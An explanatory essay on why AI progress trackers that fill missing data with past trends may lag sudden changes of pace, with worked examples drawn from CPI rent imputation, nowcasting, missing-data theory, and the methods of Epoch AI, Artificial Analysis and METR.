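# Why AI progress indicators that fill gaps with trends may miss sudden changes of pace

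## What AI progress trackers measure and where their data run out

An AI progress tracker is a regularly updated indicator of how advanced artificial intelligence is and how fast it is advancing. Some trackers measure what AI systems can do, while others measure the computing hardware used for AI, customer spending on AI products, or AI's effect on the whole economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, recommends that governments tie contingency plans to observable indicators, such as an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks on its own. If an indicator is slow to register a change, the plans tied to it will also start late.

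No tracker has complete data. Companies keep figures private, nobody has yet run some of the tests, and official statistics come out after the period they describe. The people who build trackers fill some of these gaps with estimates, often by assuming that the recent trend continued. This does little harm while the pace is steady, but it may miss a speedup or slowdown.

### Four kinds of tracker

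Capability trackers score AI models by their results on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as sets of exam questions or programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026.

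Input trackers measure what goes into building and running AI, especially computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many specialized AI chips large designers, including Nvidia and Google, have sold or shipped since 2022. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI converts the totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

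Some trackers measure how much customers use AI and how much they spend on it. Epoch AI's database on AI companies includes their annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, often a single month's, extrapolated over a year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned in the eleven months before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025.

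The fourth kind of tracker monitors the economy for effects of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is named after economist William Nordhaus's term for a point past which advances in information technology make growth rise rapidly. The lab follows twelve US series, such as productivity growth, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each series, it uses data up to 2019 to estimate the range of values that ordinary fluctuation would produce, then checks where the latest one-year average falls. A value at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. In the version of July 1, 2026, two series showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

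### Where the data run out

A new model usually has few test results at first. Epoch AI leaves a model out of its index until it has at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prominent models tend to get more results over time, but a minor model that no longer attracts interest may never get enough.

Trackers omit models that a company has built but not yet released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most closely watched series of capability tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update in that series, covers public models. Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but Epoch AI plots its index by release date, so the index never shows the months when the company had the model and the public did not. If the company never releases the model, it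 never appears in the data.

Companies also keep some figures private. Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips it deploys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Google's chip partner Broadcom and an estimated price per chip. Occasionally a company discloses a figure that allows such an estimate to be checked. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model had estimated 2.54 million, about 15% too low. For the previous generation, Hopper, the model gave 4.3 million against a disclosed 4 million. Most private figures never get a check like this. Even outside reviewers with privileged access cannot always publish what they see. The nonprofit METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority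 of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that the most capable models are among the least transparent.

Another problem is that official statistics arrive late. A statistical agency has to collect returns from firms and households before it can publish, and it often corrects the first figure when more returns come in, as happens with US payroll numbers. Several of the Stanford lab's series, including those on the stock of software and computing equipment, come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, so they can be updated only when the bureau releases new data. The missing figures nearly always arrive, but they may not arrive soon enough. In the note that launched the project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026),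 the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, wrote that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators" of AI's effects.

The last kind of gap occurs when a test becomes too easy for the best models. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can only distinguish models in its middle range, since bad and terrible models both score 0%, and very good and extraordinary ones both score 100%. Stanford HAI calls the upper end of this problem saturation, and reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Results become less precise shortly before a test saturates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured in a human expert's working time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66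 hours.

When AI models outgrow a test, its makers can only add harder material. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR did so in November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Researchers can then run older models on the new test if they still have access to them, but this gives a somewhat different measure and doesn't fill in the missing end of the old one.

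### The vocabulary

Imputation means putting an estimated value where a measurement is missing. For example, Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not line up with calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales to divide them among calendar quarters. A trend imputation assumes that a series kept moving at its past rate. Epoch AI did this in an earlier study of AI company revenue, fitting exponential trends to figures reported in the news media for OpenAI and Anthropic.

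An inflection is a lasting increase or decrease in a series' rate of change. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slowdown is a downward inflection.

A level jump is a one-off step, after which the old rate resumes. Between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped. This was a level jump if shipments return to their former growth rate from the higher level, and an inflection if they keep growing faster. Nobody can tell which it is when the step happens. The same goes for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above the earlier trend of the capabilities index but is, as Bogaart and colleagues noted, "just one data point".

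A vintage is the version of a data series that was available on a given date, and a revision is the difference between an earlier and a later vintage for the same period. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166. By November 11, 2026, the score was 169, a revision of three points. Epoch AI fits its index to all models and benchmarks at once, so a model's score can change because somebody tested a different model. Changing the tests can also revise a growth rate. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

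A nowcast is an estimate of the current value of a quantity whose official figure is not yet out. For instance, economists nowcast this quarter's growth in gross domestic product from monthly data already published on jobs, sales and factory output.

### Why an inflection depends on the scale

Whether a series seems to have changed pace depends on the axis it is drawn on. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 30. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 40. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis it makes a steepening curve that looks like a speed-up.

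Additions to AI computing capacity are a good example. The table applies the two growth rates in round numbers, with additions at the start of 2023 set to 1.

| Start of year | New capacity per quarter (2023 = 1) | Increase over the year before | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | | |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling about every nine months. Whether the pace has changed depends on how it is measured. The build-out sped up every year if pace means the yearly increase (5, then 9, then 22.5), but if pace means the yearly multiple, it slowed sharply at the start of 2024 and then held steady. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends down once, its slope falling by about half, and then runs straight.

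Quantities that grow by multiplication, such as chips, revenue or time horizons, usually go on a logarithmic axis, where an inflection is a bend in the line. The Epoch Capabilities Index belongs on an ordinary axis because Epoch AI designed it so that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady climb in the index went with steady doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio changes, progress could follow a straight line on one measure and bend on the other.

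### The argument that trackers lag

Sarma and colleagues call for monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities, not just extrapolate trends. The argument that existing trackers will be late to show a change of pace has five premises.

1. Where data are missing, trackers fill the gap with the past trend.
2. A value filled in this way contains no news of a change, because it comes from data recorded before the change.
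3. The gaps are largest for the newest period and for the strongest models, which is where a change would appear first.
4. Economic statistics built in this way have lagged at recessions.
5. AI trackers are like those economic statistics in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that AI trackers lag when the pace of progress changes. Premises 1 to 3 describe a mechanism that would produce the lag, while premises 4 and 5 appeal to precedent, so evidence against one line of support does not refute the other. The conclusion concerns only the lag caused by filled values, since even an indicator with complete data needs time to distinguish a new rate from noise. A tracker filled with the old trend would understate progress after a speed-up and overstate it after a slowdown.

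## How filling gaps with a past trend delays a change

The argument's second premise, that a filled-in value contains no information about a change, holds for only some ways of filling a gap. When it holds, the lag depends on how much of the index the tracker has to fill in and how long the real data take to arrive.

### Four ways to fill a gap

In October 2025, a government shutdown stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from collecting rent data for the Consumer Price Index. *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026), by Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS, compares the bureau's way of filling the gap with several others.

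The bureau splits its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys one panel a month, so it surveys each panel every six months. It converts the panel's six-month rent increase into a monthly average and raises the index by that much. The bureau had last surveyed the October panel in April 2025, and the panel's next survey was due in April 2026.

The bureau used carry-forward, copying the April 2025 rents into October, so the rent index did not move that month. This method uses no information about the present. *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of the International Monetary Fund's price manual, warns that carry-forward biases an index towards zero change and then causes a large step when real prices return. This happened in April 2026, when the rent index rose 0.49% because it recorded a whole year of the panel's increases in a single month.

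Interpolation estimates a missing value from the known values on either side of it. Bowman and Brown averaged the index changes for September and November. The result contains information about October only because they had the November figure. The newest period has no later value, so a tracker can't interpolate it. Interpolation can also blur the date of a change in the historical record. Suppose a series grows at 10 points a year for six months and then at 20 for six months, but the tracker only has values for the start and end of the year. Interpolation gives a steady 15, so the speed-up seems to start six months early, at half its real size.

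The US Bureau of Economic Analysis fills gaps in the data for its first estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) with trend projections (BEA, 2024). Bowman and Brown's version of trend imputation averaged the October panel's six-month changes since April 2021. Like carry-forward, trend imputation uses no information about the present. It assumes that the rate of change stayed the same, rather than the level.

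Cross-sectional imputation, the bureau's usual method, estimates a missing value from current measurements of other things. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau first looks at how the prices of similar items moved in the same month, since the index is supposed to record current prices and not past trends. The bureau carries an old price forward only when it has no similar items to use. It had none in October 2025 because it collected no survey data that month. The closest substitute in Bowman and Brown's comparison was the change in the November panel, which compares November rents with May rents and so covers five of the six months that the October panel would have covered.

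The table shows how much each method raised the rent index in October and how much of the increase it left for April 2026, when the bureau surveyed the missing panel again.

| Way of filling the gap | Change in October 2025 | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward (published) | 0.00% | 0.49% |
| Interpolation | 0.26% | 0.23% |
| Trend imputation | 0.44% | 0.05% |
| Another panel's change | 0.24% | 0.26% |

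If the panel's rents rose evenly over the year, they rose about 0.24% in each half, and trend imputation overshot by almost as much as carry-forward undershot. It missed a slowdown because its trend included earlier years in which rents rose faster. It left only 0.05% for April, less than the published index rose in any of the previous five months. Rents may not have risen evenly, so the October error may not have been exactly that large. But the two methods that used autumn data gave a much more plausible split.

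In a larger test at Spain's statistical office, described in *Early Estimates of the Industrial Turnover Index using Statistical Learning Algorithms*, Barragán, Barreñada and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to predict the sales of every industrial establishment that had not yet reported, for each of 60 months from May 2016 to April 2021. They made predictions first from past months alone, then again as returns came in. With past data alone, the middle half of the errors in the overall index ran from −2.5% to +1.9%. That range narrowed to between −1.2% and +1.3% with the returns that had arrived 20 days after the end of the month, and to between −0.2% and +0.6% at 29 days. Some of this improvement comes from having fewer gaps to fill, but Barragán and colleagues report that the partial returns were enough to detect turning points such as the start of the COVID crisis.

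*Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same office, explains that predicting from past data is risky because using an old model on a new period assumes that the relationships in the model have not changed. Without a current sample, nobody can check this assumption.

Cross-sectional imputation also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the comparison group. In the IMF chapter's worked example, one shop's price is 5.99 in February and then goes missing. By May, the average change at all the other shops implies a price of 6.17, while the change at similar independent shops implies 6.34. The item returns in June at 6.25. Both estimates are closer to that price than the 5.99 that carry-forward would have given, but they differ by nearly 3%.

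The second premise therefore holds for carry-forward and trend imputation but not for cross-sectional imputation, which can reflect a change if that change also affects what the tracker has measured.

### How large the lag is

Suppose data arrive after a delay L for series that make up a share w of an index's weight, and the tracker fills the gap by assuming those series kept growing at the old rate, g0. At time zero, every series switches to a new growth rate, g1.

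After a time t shorter than L, the late series have really grown by g1 × t, but the tracker has them growing by g0 × t. Since they make up a share w of the index, the published level is too low by w(g1 − g0)t. Once t is longer than L, the tracker has real data for everything except the most recent stretch of length L, so the error stops growing. In general:

shortfall = w(g1 − g0) × min(t, L)

Here min(t, L) is the smaller of t and L. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as chips or revenue, the same formula applies to the logarithm of the index.

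For example, suppose an index averages ten series with equal weights, and all ten go from rising 10 points a year to rising 20. Four of the series are up to date and six arrive six months late, so w is 0.6 and L is half a year. Six months after the change, the true index is up 10 points. The four timely series are also up 10, but the tracker fills in the six late ones at the old pace, which puts them up only 5. The published index is therefore up 7, a pace of 14 points a year instead of the true 20.

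For the same reason, the published index overstates progress during a slowdown. If the ten series had been rising by 20 points a year and slowed to 10, the true index would be up 5 points after six months. The published index would be up 8, an annual pace of 16 points. The table sets the index at 100 when the pace changes and gives the first published figure for each date.

| Months after the change | Speed-up: true | Speed-up: published | Slowdown: true | Slowdown: published |
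|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 105 | 103.5 | 102.5 | 104 |
| 6 | 110 | 107 | 105 | 108 |
| 9 | 115 | 112 | 107.5 | 110.5 |
| 12 | 120 | 117 | 110 | 113 |

For the first six months, the published pace shows only 40% of the change, which is the share of the index that the tracker can measure on time. After that, the published pace is right, but the level of each new figure is 3 points off until the late data arrive and the tracker revises it.

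However, the pace is right only if readers compare first published figures with each other. At month 12, the tracker has complete data for month 6, so it revises that figure from 107 to 110. The figure for month 12 is still 117. A chart of the latest vintage therefore shows a rise of only 7 points in the last six months, which is again a pace of 14 points a year. As long as the tracker keeps filling gaps at the old rate, the end of the line will always look too flat, even years after the speed-up, and readers could easily mistake this for a new slowdown.

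If the late data never arrive, the error keeps growing. With six series permanently missing, the published index falls another 6 points behind every year. After two years it is 12 points too low and still rising at 14 points a year. This case matters for AI because companies may never disclose some figures.

When data arrive continuously with a fixed lag, carry-forward delays the indicator's change of pace by the same amount as trend imputation. In both cases the late series keep moving at the old rate until the first data from after the change come in. Unlike trend imputation, carry-forward leaves the level too low even when the pace hasn't changed. In the ten-series example, the level would be 3 points too low before the speed-up and 6 points too low afterwards.

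### Trends fitted to filled values

So far the tracker has kept using the old rate of 10. A careful tracker would re-estimate the trend as new data come in, but this helps less if the tracker also counts filled values as data.

Suppose that the six late series have stopped arriving, and that every six months the tracker fits one growth rate to all ten series. In the first half-year, four series grow at 20 and the tracker fills the other six at the past trend of 10, so it estimates 14. It then fills the second half-year at 14 and estimates 16.4, and fills the third at 16.4 and estimates 17.8. Each round removes only 40% of the remaining error. After eighteen months the estimate is still about 2 points too low, whereas fitting only the four measured series would have given 20 in the first round.

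The expectation-maximisation algorithm is a standard way to estimate a model from incomplete data. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) applies it to events that people report late, such as Covid-19 cases in Argentina. The algorithm fills in the missing counts using the current estimates of the model's parameters, re-estimates the parameters from the completed data, and repeats. In the ten-series example, repeating these steps many times on the same day would raise the estimate from 14 to 16.4 and on towards 20. The old rate keeps affecting the estimate only if the tracker stops after one round. But the algorithm reaches 20 by assuming that the missing series grow at the same rate as the measured ones, which is also the assumption behind cross-sectional imputation.

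Forecasters sometimes have little choice but to use their own estimates as data. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes how the bank filled in the missing October 2025 inflation figure with its model's estimate so that it could nowcast later months. Filling in one month is unlikely to do much harm, but the estimate adds no new information about October.

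### Error bars that are too narrow

Filled values also make an index look more certain than it is. A trend-filled value sits exactly on the trend, without the scatter of real measurements. *A review and evaluation of standard methods to handle missing data* (2019), which deals with medical studies, likewise criticizes carry-forward for ignoring the uncertainty of the filled values, which can understate the variance of the results and produce too many false positives.

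In the ten-series example, suppose the measured growth rates vary between series with a standard deviation of 6 points. After the speed-up, the four timely series average 20, with a standard error of 3. Two standard errors either side gives a range of 14 to 26, which rules out the old rate of 10. If the tracker instead treats all ten values as real, the average is 14 and the standard error about 2, giving a range of about 10 to 18. This range excludes the true rate and reaches down to the old one, because the filled values pull the average toward the old rate and also shrink the standard error.

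One remedy is multiple imputation, which *Review for Handling Missing Data with special missing mechanism* (2024) traces to the statistician Donald Rubin. The analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and the differences between the resulting datasets show how much the gaps matter. *Primary analysis method for incomplete CD4 count data from IMPI trial* (2021) argues that an analyst who wants to carry something forward should carry the distribution, not the observation. However, if every plausible value comes from the old trend, the range is wider but its centre is still 14.

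### When the reason for the gap matters

The formula assumes that the late series speed up as much as the timely ones. Whether they do may depend on why they are late. Rubin proposed the standard way of thinking about this in 1976, and *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011) summarises his three classes:

- Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any of the values. A computer fault that deletes records by chance would be an example.
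- Data are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. For example, small firms may report later than large ones, but among firms of the same size, late reporters have the same sales as prompt ones.
- Data are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even after the analyst accounts for everything visible. An AI company that discloses its revenue only after a good quarter would create gaps of this kind.

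Despite the name, data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a strong pattern, as long as the analyst can see what the pattern depends on. Similar cases with data can then stand in for the ones without.

The IMPI trial shows how the reason for a gap can bias a result. Researchers measured patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, but some patients dropped out. When the analysts carried forward each dropout's last count, the average rose over time. That estimate was probably too optimistic, because some of those patients may have lost part of the treatment's benefit after they left.

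The same thing can happen in an index of ten series. Suppose the true index still speeds up to 20 points a year, but the four timely series rise at 14 and the six late ones at 24, perhaps because the fastest-growing companies are also the most secretive. With trend imputation, the published index is up 5.8 points after six months, not 7 as before, so its pace is 11.6 points a year and the speed-up is barely visible. In the formula, g1 has to be the new rate of the late series, not of the whole index. Cross-sectional imputation no longer solves the problem, because it gives the late series the same growth as the timely ones, and the published pace is 14 instead of 20.

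If the tracker knows that secretive companies grow faster, and a few of them report on time, it can use those few as the comparison group. The data are then missing at random. If none of them report, or if each company's silence depends on its own growth, the data are missing not at random, and no timely series can serve as a comparison group. Capability trackers face the same problem when a laboratory holds back a model because it is unusually capable. If laboratories held back models because they were disappointing, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

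*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out that nobody can test whether data are missing at random, so trackers can't settle the question by inspecting their own data. It quotes Rubin's advice that statisticians should think much more often about the process that causes the gaps. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this advice into a method in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, including what causes each value to go missing, and checks whether any link between a value and its absence remains after accounting for the observed data.

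Mathur and colleagues also show that adding more data to an imputation can make it worse. In their study of sexual identity in Stockholm, using income to help fill the gaps pushed the estimated effects towards zero. For a tracker, it may therefore be better to fill a gap using a series that influences the missing one, or influences whether it is missing, than using the most closely correlated series.

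Rubin's classes of missing data are used to judge when observed data can stand in for missing data. Trend imputation doesn't use observed data from other series, so it causes a lag even when the gaps are completely random. In the original example, the published pace would have been 14 even if the six late series had been late by chance.

### The case for trend imputation

Waiting for the real data is usually worse than filling the gaps. If the ten-series tracker published each month's figure only once all ten series were in, it would show none of the speed-up for six months, whereas trend imputation shows 40% of it immediately.

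The Conference Board, a business research organisation, faced this choice with its Leading Economic Index, which aims to signal turning points in the US economy about seven months ahead. Like the example here, the index has ten components, which are listed in *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*. Some, such as stock prices, are available immediately, while others arrive late. The old method used data from the same month for every component, so it ignored the latest stock prices and interest rates. The new method, described in *The Composite Index of Leading Economic Indicators*, fills the late series with simple forecasts so that the index can include the latest data for the rest. For example, The Conference Board estimated the late building permits figure for November 2025 from a model of the series' own past, according to *Conference Board Leading Economic Index November 2025*.

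In *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz found that the index with filled values forecast the economy significantly better than the old one in tests that recreated real-time conditions. The Conference Board published the paper, so it was judging its own method, but the result is unsurprising because most of the gain should come from using the timely series sooner. This supports filling gaps in general, and would support cross-sectional imputation just as well.

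The argument for filling gaps with a trend, rather than with estimates based on the few series already available, is that the trend is less noisy. Those early series are an erratic guide to the ones still to come, whereas a long-run trend hardly changes from month to month. Smaller revisions are also one of the arguments for filling gaps with a trend in US payroll figures.

In the ten-series example, suppose again that growth rates vary between series with a standard deviation of 6 points a year, and that the tracker knows the old trend exactly. While the pace is steady, trend imputation is clearly more accurate. Its estimate of the full index's growth has a root-mean-square error of about 1.5 points a year, because it misses the ups and downs of the six late series. The cross-sectional method, which fills the gaps with the average of the four timely series, has an error of about 2.3 points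 because it also adds the noise of those four. In the half-year after the speed-up, trend imputation underestimates growth by 6 points a year, while the error of the cross-sectional method stays at 2.3.

Trend imputation has the lower average squared error of the two methods if fewer than about one half-year in eleven follows a change of this size. If the tracker corrects its trend after six months, that threshold is one inflection every five or six years. The threshold is sensitive to noise. With half as much variation between series, inflections would have to be more than 20 years apart for trend imputation to have the lower error.

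This comparison gives equal weight to a half-year of steady progress and a turning point. That may suit a tracker whose readers mostly want a stable estimate of the current level, but it doesn't suit governments that tie contingency plans to indicators, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, because those plans are meant for changes of pace.

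## How AI capability trackers handle missing scores

The argument's first premise, that trackers fill gaps with the past trend, is mostly false for capability trackers. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's ability from the tests the model has taken. METR leaves a model off its chart until it has a measurement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, sometimes shows an estimate until it has run its own tests. The third premise, that the gaps are largest for the newest and strongest models, holds up better. Such gaps can delay a tracker even if it doesn't fill them with a trend.

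### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a number for its ability, and each benchmark has a number for its difficulty on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

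expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. The table shows the expected scores on each.

| Ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
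| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models of nearly equal ability better than WeirdML does, but only within a narrow range. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes 13 extra points of ability on ARC-AGI, compared with 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that fit the scores it has. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable ability estimates, because other models took both tests and their results show which was harder.

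Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks in the current version.

Epoch AI leaves missing scores blank. It fits the formula only to real scores and makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date, developer or computing power. Shuffling the release dates of all 264 models would leave every model's overall score unchanged, so the method can't pull a new model towards the old trend. It does assume that a model's results on the tests it has taken predict how well it would do on the others, which amounts to cross-sectional imputation.

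In the original version of the index, Ho and colleagues added a penalty on extreme parameter values to keep the fit stable when data are scarce. Such a penalty tends to pull estimates towards the middle of the scale, especially for models with few scores. A new record-holder sits at the top of the scale, so its first estimate would tend to be too low, which could slow the index slightly.

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it using the data. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the aim was to better justify the estimates of uncertainty. The method initially treats all abilities within a very wide range as equally plausible, so its starting assumptions don't lower a strong model's estimated ability. Its assumptions about slopes are stricter, so a new benchmark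 with few results gets a slope close to those of the other benchmarks until it has enough data to support a different one.

The published score is the average of the plausible values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that interval spans nearly three months of progress. These intervals reflect noise in the scores a model has, so a model whose results all agree will have a narrow interval, even if it would have done much better or worse on tests that nobody has run.

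### Skills that the scores don't cover

Filling gaps from other tests works if a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, which is broadly true of AI models. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with the real ones and found an average R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

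Anthropic's Claude models, however, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills.

A tracker can miss a new skill that shows up only on tests a model hasn't taken. Suppose a model has taken four equally informative tests, and each implies an ability of 160. A fifth test, of long office projects, would imply 180, but nobody has run it yet, so the index gives the model 160. When the fifth result arrives, the score rises to about 164, the average of the five.

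The index therefore showed none of the 20-point gain until the fifth result came in. Even with complete data, it shows only a fifth of it, because it gives one number to a model with two very different levels of skill. If models kept improving only at long projects, the index would show only a fifth of the speed-up until Epoch AI added more tests of that kind.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a model has taken four tests on which progress continues but skipped those on which progress has stalled, the index misses the slowdown.

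One partial solution is to score different skills separately. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. The post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four skills for each model. It cites people as the clearest example of the need for this, because most of them are nearly perfect at abstract reasoning puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both. But each additional score needs its own data, and new models have few results. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a subject, with scores between 5% and 95%, before it publishes a score for that subject.

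Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them and such scores hardly distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. If so, the first models to do slightly better would tend to get too much credit, and the index would run a little ahead of actual progress.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

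Artificial Analysis uses a simple weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

A weighted average needs a value for every test. Leaving out a test and spreading its weight over the others amounts to assuming that the model would have got its average score on the missing test. Unlike item response theory, a plain average can't adjust for some tests being harder than others, so it will usually be too high if the model skipped the hardest test.

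Artificial Analysis avoids most missing scores by running the tests itself, under the same conditions for all models, so developers can't improve their scores by reporting only their best results. Small gaps remain within the tests. If a question fails after 30 automatic retries, staff review it by hand, and Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results that persistent technical failures have distorted. When every available service for a model blocks a question, the model may lose marks for it, which amounts to filling the gap with zero. Artificial Analysis considers this effect too small to matter.

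The index carries forward old ratings in one component, the AA-Briefcase test of long office projects. Part of the grading compares two models' work on the same task and feeds into an Elo rating, like those of chess players. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. It freezes each model's rating on the day it adds the model to the index, which keeps old scores stable when new competitors arrive. Freezing ratings doesn't delay the index, because each new model gets its own current rating.

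The estimates that appear before testing are more of a concern. Artificial Analysis has labelled some scores, often those of older models, as estimates pending its own evaluation. It seems to have continued this with version 5, introduced in October 2026. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models copies their total scores from Artificial Analysis. In his notes on the version 5 scores, with data as of November 2, 2026, he explains that he records the estimate if a model's page shows one while the independent evaluation is pending.

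It is unclear how Artificial Analysis makes these estimates. If it uses the developer's own results on similar tests, an estimate can reflect a sudden improvement, though it will probably be too generous. If it adds a typical gain to the score of the developer's previous model, that is trend imputation, and a sudden jump won't appear until the real tests are done. Raschka's gallery also shows how an estimate can spread. Once someone copies it into another dataset, later users may mistake it for a measurement.

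If most of the estimated scores are for older models, they have little effect on the newest scores but make the baseline trend less reliable. An analyst who overestimates the older models' scores will underestimate how fast AI has improved since.

New versions of the index create more gaps of this kind. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 replaced three tests as the company moved from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tasks. Older models have no scores on the new tests until somebody tests them again. Scores from different versions also aren't comparable, and a chart that combined them would show a sudden drop on the day of the change.

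### METR's time horizons

To find out how long each task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. METR then runs the model six times on each task. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, METR's original method fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

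log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number *a* reflects how good the model is, and *b* is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and it equals 2^(a/b). GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian stress that this calculation does not use release dates. METR uses them only to place each model on the chart. The chart's steady exponential growth comes from the measurements, as it does in Epoch AI's index.

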